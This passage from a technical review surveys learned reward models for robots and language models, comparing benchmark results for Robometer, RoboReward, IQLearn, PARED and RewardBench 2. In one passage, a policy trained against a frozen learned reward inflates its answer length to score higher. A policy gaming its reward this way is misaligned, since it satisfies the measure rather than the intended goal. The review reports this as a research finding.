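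Robometer, by Liang and colleagues, is the largest of these projects. Its training set has 1,059,370 recordings of people and 21 types of robot. About 140,000 of the recordings come from collections that include failed attempts, and nearly three quarters of those 140,000 come from simulators.

Failed attempts are difficult to label with a progress score. If a robot carries a cup most of the way to a plate and drops it, there is no obvious number for the last frame. It is much easier to say that another attempt, which reached the plate, was better. Robometer therefore learns from comparisons as well as from progress scores. In training, the network receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each, and minimises

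L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success.

- The progress loss applies to the first video if it shows a success. As in ReWiND, the target for frame t of T is t/T. The network spreads its probability over ten levels of progress, and the score is the average.
- The preference loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the better of the two videos. It is 0.11 if the network gives the better video 90%, and 2.3 if it gives it 10%.
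- The success loss trains the network to tell, at each frame, whether the task is already complete.

Each pair of videos shows a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction, the right task and a different one, or a successful attempt and a rewound version of the same video. No one has to compare the videos by hand. The progress labels did need one manual correction, because operators often keep recording after the task is done. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each collection and marked where the task ended, which took about two minutes per collection.

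Once trained, the model needs only one video and an instruction.

### Recordings from three laboratories

Many earlier tests of reward models used held-out recordings from the same collections as the training data, with the same robots, rooms and cameras. Liang and colleagues made new recordings at three universities, and none of the models they compared had trained on these recordings. They report 976 recordings in total, but their breakdown by robot adds up to 571.

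The first column of results below is the correlation between a model's scores and time in successful recordings. The second measures how well the model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It is the number of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs. If there were no ties, a score of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

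| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| ReWiND's design, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

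VLAC estimates the change in progress between two frames, and Robo-Dopamine builds a score from such changes. The text of the Robometer paper gives its ranking score as 0.66, but the table gives 0.64, which is the average of the results for the separate robots.

Robometer's lead over RoboReward is probably a little smaller than it looks. Ties earn no credit in this measure, and RoboReward produces many of them because it has only five possible scores. RoboReward is also meant to judge finished attempts, whereas the correlation test requires a score at every frame.

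ReWiND scored 0.01, which means it ranked attempts no better than chance, even with a million recordings. It had also ranked attempts badly in its own tests when it had no demonstrations from the test environment, and more data from elsewhere did not make up for the lack. ReWiND trains only a small network of its own, while Robometer adapts a vision-language model with four billion parameters. The large dataset seems to help in a new laboratory because Robometer starts from a pretrained model.

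These results are mainly evidence about changed scenes and robots. The tasks include folding a towel, stirring a pot and moving a banana, which are similar to many in the training data. Robometer is also better at recognising the wrong task than a poor attempt at the right one. In choosing between two videos, it was right 97.6% of the time when they showed different tasks and 82.5% when they showed attempts of different quality.

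### The value of comparisons and failures

Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer with some of its parts removed, once on the full dataset and once in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks. They trained the LIBERO versions on 1,709 demonstrations, with or without added failures, and tested them on tasks that the demonstrations did not include. The results are ranking scores.

| Version | New tasks in LIBERO | New laboratories |
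|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress, preferences and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

In the new laboratories, adding comparisons raised the ranking score even without recorded failures. Adding the failures then raised it further, but by less. The correlation with time was between 0.93 and 0.95 for all three versions, so a test on successful recordings alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

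Robometer trains on thousands of real failures, but rewound videos still improved its results. Removing them reduced the ranking score in new laboratories from 0.64 to 0.48, a larger drop than from removing pairs of different tasks or pairs of better and worse attempts. Giving the network both videos in a pair at once also helped. A version that scored each video separately and then compared the scores reached only 0.33.

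The LIBERO column is the better evidence about changed goals, since the model had no demonstrations of the test tasks. For two of these tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, Liang and colleagues also trained policies from scratch. With Robometer's reward, the policies needed a quarter to half as much practice as with only a signal for success. All the tasks used the same simulator, so these models, like ReWiND, did have demonstrations from the target environment.

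### From 20% to 85% on a real robot

The main test on a real robot started from π₀, a general-purpose policy trained on a large collection of recordings of the same type of arm. The robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. Without further training, π₀ succeeded in 20% of attempts. After about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward, it succeeded in 85%, or 17 of 20 trials. With RoboReward's reward, it reached 55%.

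Nobody demonstrated the task, and a person only put the objects back. Robometer ended an attempt when its estimated probability of success passed 0.6, so nobody had to signal success, whereas a person had to do this for ReWiND. In a second task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

RoboReward did worse largely because it rewarded the wrong actions. In the bowl task, it often gave the full 5 out of 5 when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. It signalled success wrongly 45 times and correctly 6 times in that task, while Robometer did so correctly 18 times and never wrongly. In the corn task, RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot dropped the corn near the pot. RoboReward's altered instructions should have taught it to detect such errors,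 but evidently they did not do so reliably in a cluttered scene. The evidence comes from a competing group and covers only two tasks, but the imbalance between false and correct signals in the bowl task is large.

Robometer and π₀ were both trained on the same large collection of robot data, which includes the type of arm used in this experiment, and moving a bowl is a common task. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn in a new scene without new demonstrations if both its policy and its reward model were already trained on extensive data from that type of arm.

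### What the tests measure

Chen and colleagues also compared TOPReward with Robometer, but in their tests TOPReward did better. On their own recordings, TOPReward's rank correlation with time was 0.94 and Robometer's was 0.86. In another test, they scored the final state of each of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and measured the share of the total score that went to the correct pairs. That share was 0.42 for TOPReward and 0.15 for Robometer, compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

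Both groups ran TOPReward on versions of the same open model, so the difference probably comes from the tests. Liang and colleagues rank attempts by the final probability of "true". Chen and colleagues detect success by combining several prompts and measuring how much the probability of "true" rises relative to that of "false" over the attempt. With that score, TOPReward separated successes from failures about as well as Robometer did. The prompt format may also matter. The measure based on 20 instructions depends partly on how widely a model spreads its scores, which may favour TOPReward. Each method did best in its own designers' tests, so a comparison by a third group would be more convincing than either.

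In their July 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that the common tests measure different properties. A high correlation with time shows that scores follow the order of events, but not that a score of 0.5 means the task is half done. A model can also produce scores that rise smoothly regardless of the instruction. If a policy improves with a reward, the reward was useful, but exploration, policy design and how people reset the scene also affect the result, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that better policies alone do not show that a reward measures progress accurately.

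In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate models on recordings from 24 datasets, one to estimate progress, one to detect completion and one to compare two frames. The progress model chooses one of eleven levels from 0 to 1, and its average error on held-out data was 0.30, compared with 0.38 for the same network before training. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven levels, as the training frames are, a model that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of 0.27. Even so, Wu and colleagues report that the progress model's rewards improved policies on simulated tasks held out from its training, and improved them more than the other two models' rewards did. This suggests that a reward can help a robot learn even when its absolute values are inaccurate.

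### Mistakes and recovery

Progress scores are hardest to interpret after a mistake, because the robot may be in a state that looks late in the task but that it reached in the wrong way. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, therefore score changes instead of states. Their model learns from successful recordings only. It predicts how the scene should change over the next few frames, then compares the prediction with what happened. Apart from small constants, the reward is

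r = d·m − 0.3(1 − m),

where d runs from −1 for a change in the opposite direction to 1 for the predicted direction, and m is the size of the smaller change divided by that of the larger. A change that matches the prediction earns 1. One in the right direction but twice as large earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, a robot that stalls gets about −0.3, and one that undoes its work at the expected speed gets −1. Zhang and colleagues report that this separates successes from failures better than progress scores do, and that policies exploit its errors less.

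*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (October 2026) presents a benchmark that tests progress scores on real mistakes. It contains 3,156 recordings of one type of robot turning parcels and scanning medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped bottle. Of the recordings, 263 contain a mistake, and all of them end in success. The correlation between progress score and time is a poor measure here, because it falls when a model correctly lowers its score after a mistake.

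The benchmark uses a formula to set the correct progress value for every frame. During a mistake, progress falls as fast as it was rising before, but never below zero. If it stood at 0.5 and was rising by 0.01 per frame, a 20-frame mistake would lower it to 0.3. A dropped bottle and an empty grasp of the same length therefore lower progress by the same amount, although the dropped bottle may be much harder to recover from. The benchmark can show whether a model detects setbacks, but it is less useful for testing whether the model can judge how serious they are.

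The same paper presents a progress model called REMORA. Like Robometer, REMORA spreads its probability over levels of progress, but instead of taking the average, it chooses the likely level closest to its previous estimate. If a scene could belong to either of two stages, at 0.2 and 0.8, the average of 0.5 would match neither. On the bottle task, where a fifth of the test recordings contained mistakes, choosing the level this way gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for the median. SARM, the model based on marked stages, had an error of 0.035 and ordered the frames slightly better than REMORA.

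REMORA and SARM were both trained on the test tasks, with more than a thousand recordings of each task. The benchmark did not include Robometer or any other general model, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a user loses by relying on one. Robometer has known weaknesses on long tasks. It processes only eight frames at a time, so it may miss an earlier event that matters. On a coffee-making task, its score stalled or fell when the instruction was short, and rose steadily only when the instruction described the steps in detail.

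### Where data from the new task still helps

Robometer improved greatly when it was trained on data from the target domain. Liang and colleagues tested it on RoboFAC, a collection of about 10,700 recordings covering 16 tasks, and then trained it further on the same collection.

| Model | Ranking of attempts on RoboFAC |
|---|---|
| Robometer, no further training | 0.436 |
| Robometer, small added layers trained | 0.786 |
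| Robometer, whole network trained | 0.802 |
| Original vision-language model, whole network trained | 0.102 |

The last row shows that the new data was not enough without the earlier training on a million recordings. Training the small added layers took about eight hours on one graphics card. Nearly nine tenths of the RoboFAC recordings show failures, so most of the useful data was not demonstrations. A robot can produce failures by itself, but someone still has to label them.

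Some general reward models are designed to use a demonstration. Robo-Dopamine was trained on more than 3,400 hours of recordings, but Chen and colleagues say that adapting it to a new task requires demonstrations of that task. According to Liang and colleagues, it requires a picture of the goal and further training on one example. When they tested it without the picture, it still ranked attempts almost as well as RoboReward did, so the demonstration may improve its scores without being essential to them. ProgressLM, also from 2026, can take a demonstration as part of its input instead of training on it. According to Zhang and colleagues, a demonstration specifies the procedure as well as the final state, but it can mislead the model if the camera or the robot differs.

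As with VIP's towel folding, the policy may need demonstrations even when the reward model does not. In one Robometer experiment, an arm of a type missing from the training data learned to put bread in an oven. The reward model needed no examples, but the policy learned entirely from recordings of 30 successful and 45 failed attempts at the task. In another experiment, researchers started with 50 unlabeled recordings of a two-armed robot doing five tasks in random order. They cut these into 615 pieces, used Robometer to pick the 100 that best matched an instruction, and trained a policy on them. On the two tasks they tested, it succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on pieces chosen by the best other method. Nobody had to record or label demonstrations for a particular task, but the robot had already done each task in those 50 recordings.

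## Demonstrations and reward models for language models, 2022 to 2026

A robot's reward model needs a description of the task as an extra input, but a language model already has one, because every answer starts from the user's request, or prompt. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a Markov decision process in which everything except the reward is known. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is".

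The dynamics are the same for every task, at least while the model is writing a single answer. A new task can concern a new subject, which resembles a changed scene, or ask for something different, which is a changed goal. A reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x takes both the subject and the goal into account, so the same network can score a sonnet and an answer about tax, though how well it scores them depends on its training.

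### Learning from comparisons

People usually find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore train most reward models on comparisons, an approach that OpenAI's InstructGPT made popular in 2022. For each prompt, a person or another model picks the better of two responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual loss:

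L = average of log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen))).

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 0, and 2.13 if the scores are reversed. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training on these comparisons doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. A simpler way to use the reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model generates N answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one.

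Sun and van der Schaar count learning a reward model from human comparisons of answers as IRL, because it infers an objective from human behaviour. But the data are judgements, not demonstrations. Developers collect them once over a wide range of prompts, and the reward model then scores answers to prompts that were not in the comparisons.

### Fine-tuning as imitation

Demonstrations for a language model are prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model. The standard way to use them is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. This is behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, show that it also minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence,

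KL(demonstrator ‖ model) = average of log(d_demonstrator(y | x) / d_model(y | x)) over the demonstrator's answers,

where d is the probability of a whole answer. This measure heavily penalises a model that gives little probability to something the demonstrator wrote, so the model tries to cover every kind of answer, even if it can't produce all of them well. The reverse divergence takes the average over the model's own answers and favours doing a few kinds well. Minimising it requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which nobody knows, but a discriminator can estimate the ratio, as in GAIL.

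Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do IRL without a discriminator. Their version of an algorithm called IQLearn minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ[V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s')]²

over the demonstrated tokens. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, and setting λ to zero leaves nothing else. Apart from scale, the bracket is the reward that Cao and colleagues derived for a noisy expert, so the second term keeps the implied reward small. It also links each token to the value of the text that follows.

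Wulfmeier and colleagues compared IQLearn with plain fine-tuning of language models on summarisation, school mathematics and translation. IQLearn's answers were slightly better and clearly more varied. On the smallest sets of summaries, plain fine-tuning began to overfit and IQLearn did not. Each update of a small model took 196 milliseconds with IQLearn, 189 with plain fine-tuning and 451 with GAIL, which was also hard to keep stable.

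The online version of IQLearn also learns from the model's own attempts. The rank correlation between its rewards and a standard quality score was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for the correctness of mathematics answers. For plain fine-tuning, all the correlations were near zero. The rewards therefore contain some information about quality, but Wulfmeier and colleagues measured this only on the tasks that supplied the demonstrations.

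### Separating good answers from the expert's style

A discriminator that compares an expert's answers with a model's may learn to recognise the expert's favourite phrases instead of what makes the answers good. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) avoid this by leaving the expert's text out of the comparison. They fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, then train a classifier to tell its answers from the original model's. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same model, so the differences should mostly reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations.

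They tested this on two tasks, using about 25,600 demonstrations from GPT-4 for harmlessness and about 42,700 for helpfulness. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the answer that the learned reward picked from many samples with the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer. On harmlessness, it preferred the picked answer in 68% of cases and the ordinary one in 18%. On helpfulness, the figures were 93% and 3%. Compared with a reward trained on human comparisons, the learned reward did better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness.

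Part of the gain comes from generating many answers, and GPT-4 may favour answers that resemble its own. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same two collections as the training prompts. The experiments don't show how a reward learned for harmlessness would score answers for another kind of task.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) use a method called PARED, which gives the discriminator only eight numbers for each answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The discriminator learns how these features and their combinations distinguish the expert's answers from the model's. Wiliński and colleagues trained one reward for answers to adults and another for answers to children, using demonstrations from GPT-5.1. The table shows how often a judge preferred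 each trained model to the original, excluding ties.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Learned reward only | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |

The reward thus captures something in the demonstrations that fine-tuning misses. But two of the eight features already contain another model's judgement of quality, so the reward did not come from the demonstrations alone.

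The reward also had to keep changing during training. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it, the fine-tuned model learned to write longer answers, which scored higher. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% when the reward was updated. Without the length feature, a frozen reward did almost as well as an updated one (83.7% and 84.6%). A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore be reusable if researchers identify and remove the features that a policy can exploit.

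Wiliński and colleagues also report transfer to a second collection of prompts, but they generated 4,000 new demonstrations and trained a new reward for it. This is evidence that the procedure works elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the old reward would. A third audience would presumably need its own demonstrations too, as each of Abbeel and Ng's driving styles did.

### Rewards from expert answers and reasoning

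Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train this ability with a program that checks the final answer, which works for arithmetic but not for poetry. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses expert answers instead. A critic receives a question with an expert's answer and the model's answer, and either identifies the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer correctly, and the model earns one when the critic picks its answer instead. Both earn a smaller reward for a tie, which keeps the critic from guessing at random once the answers are equally good.

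| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Learned critic | Program that checks answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's | 5.9% | 25.0% | (none) |

In mathematics, fine-tuning left the model slightly worse than before training (44.2%), and the best other method without a checker reached 49.3%. The critic needs an expert answer for every training question, but after training it can compare the model's own answers to new questions. Letting it choose among 16 answers raised a smaller model's score in mathematics from 41.3% to 53.6%. Cai and colleagues trained and tested each task separately, so their results don't show whether a critic trained on mathematics can judge poetry.

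Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic on good and bad examples of reasoning:

- The good examples are the expert's reasoning and any attempt by the model that reaches the expert's answer.
- The bad examples are attempts that reach a different answer and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted.

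Text from both writers appears on both sides, so the critic can't succeed by recognising style. The same formula as in AIRL converts the critic's output into a reward. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one.

The version that scores only the last token was the most stable. It beat plain fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The gains were 14 to 16 percentage points in school mathematics. In the other four combinations where it did better, which covered science and medicine, the gains were less than two points, which is within measurement uncertainty.

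Fanconi and colleagues also tested their rewards in domains where the critic had seen no demonstrations. They took 16 answers to each question from a fine-tuned model and used a critic to select one. All 18 combinations of critic and test dataset did better than random selection, including the 12 in which the critic was trained on a different dataset. One critic trained only on medical reasoning raised accuracy in mathematics by 12.1 points, as much as a critic trained on mathematics did. On medical questions, however, the mathematics critic added only 3.0 points, compared with 11.5 for the medical critic, so demonstrations from the right domain were still valuable there.

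This is the most direct evidence that a reward learned from written demonstrations can work in a new domain, but it has limits. The critics chose among finished answers, which is easier than guiding a model's training. The model that wrote the answers had also been fine-tuned, presumably on demonstrations from the test domain. All three datasets consist of problems with one correct answer, so the goal of reasoning correctly stayed the same when the subject changed.

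### General reward models on new prompts

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to test general reward models on prompts they are unlikely to have seen. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for three of the leading models from mid-2025 in five of the six domains.

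| Model | Safety | Staying on topic | Facts | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to judge | 88.1 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Malik and colleagues' own (70 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

All three did far better than chance on requests that were mostly new. They were weakest on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A response that breaks such a rule fails however well written it is, so a reward model that mainly recognises good writing will choose wrongly. These prompts come closest to a changed goal, and the low scores suggest that including the goal in the input doesn't ensure the model gives it enough weight.

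Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the first RewardBench. One can't attribute the whole drop to unfamiliar prompts, because the new benchmark also has harder questions and four choices instead of two. A high score doesn't guarantee a good training signal. Malik and colleagues found that training can go significantly worse if the reward model and the language model come from different model families.

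*RMGAP* (2026) describes a benchmark aimed more directly at changed goals. Each item has four responses in different styles, and each response is the preferred one for three differently worded prompts. Because the preferred style depends on the prompt, a reward model can't do well by always choosing the same style.

### New domains and the need for more data

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly, and that developers must either train a new one for each new setting or accept worse results. In one experiment it cites, a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The change is fairly artificial, but the result shows that a reward model can be less accurate on unusual responses even when the prompts are familiar.

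Later results are more encouraging, though mixed. *OpenReward* (2025) presents a reward model that looks up evidence before judging long answers. After training on only 27,000 examples, it did better than two earlier reward models on benchmarks outside its training data. *MemReward* (2026) uses true rewards for 20% of the questions and predicts the rewards for answers to the rest from similar questions in that 20%. On three held-out benchmarks of mathematics and everyday reasoning, a language model trained this way came within a point of one trained with all the true rewards.

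*RM-OPD* (2026) trains a specialist reward model in each of three domains, then combines them. This training evidently helped little on ordinary chat, which was not one of the three domains. The combined model chose correctly 61.0% of the time on chat, compared with 59.4% before the training. On creative writing, it scored 5.3 points higher than a model trained on all three domains at once in one test and 2.8 points lower in another.

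Training a language model with a reward in one field may also improve it in fields where nobody supplies a reward. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a model trained with rewards for medical tasks improved by 7.4 points on finance, 5.6 on law and 13.2 on chemistry. Repairing flaws in the medical rewards accounted for most of the gain on the finance and law benchmark. The trained policy transferred to the new fields, but the experiment doesn't test whether the medical reward could score a legal answer correctly.
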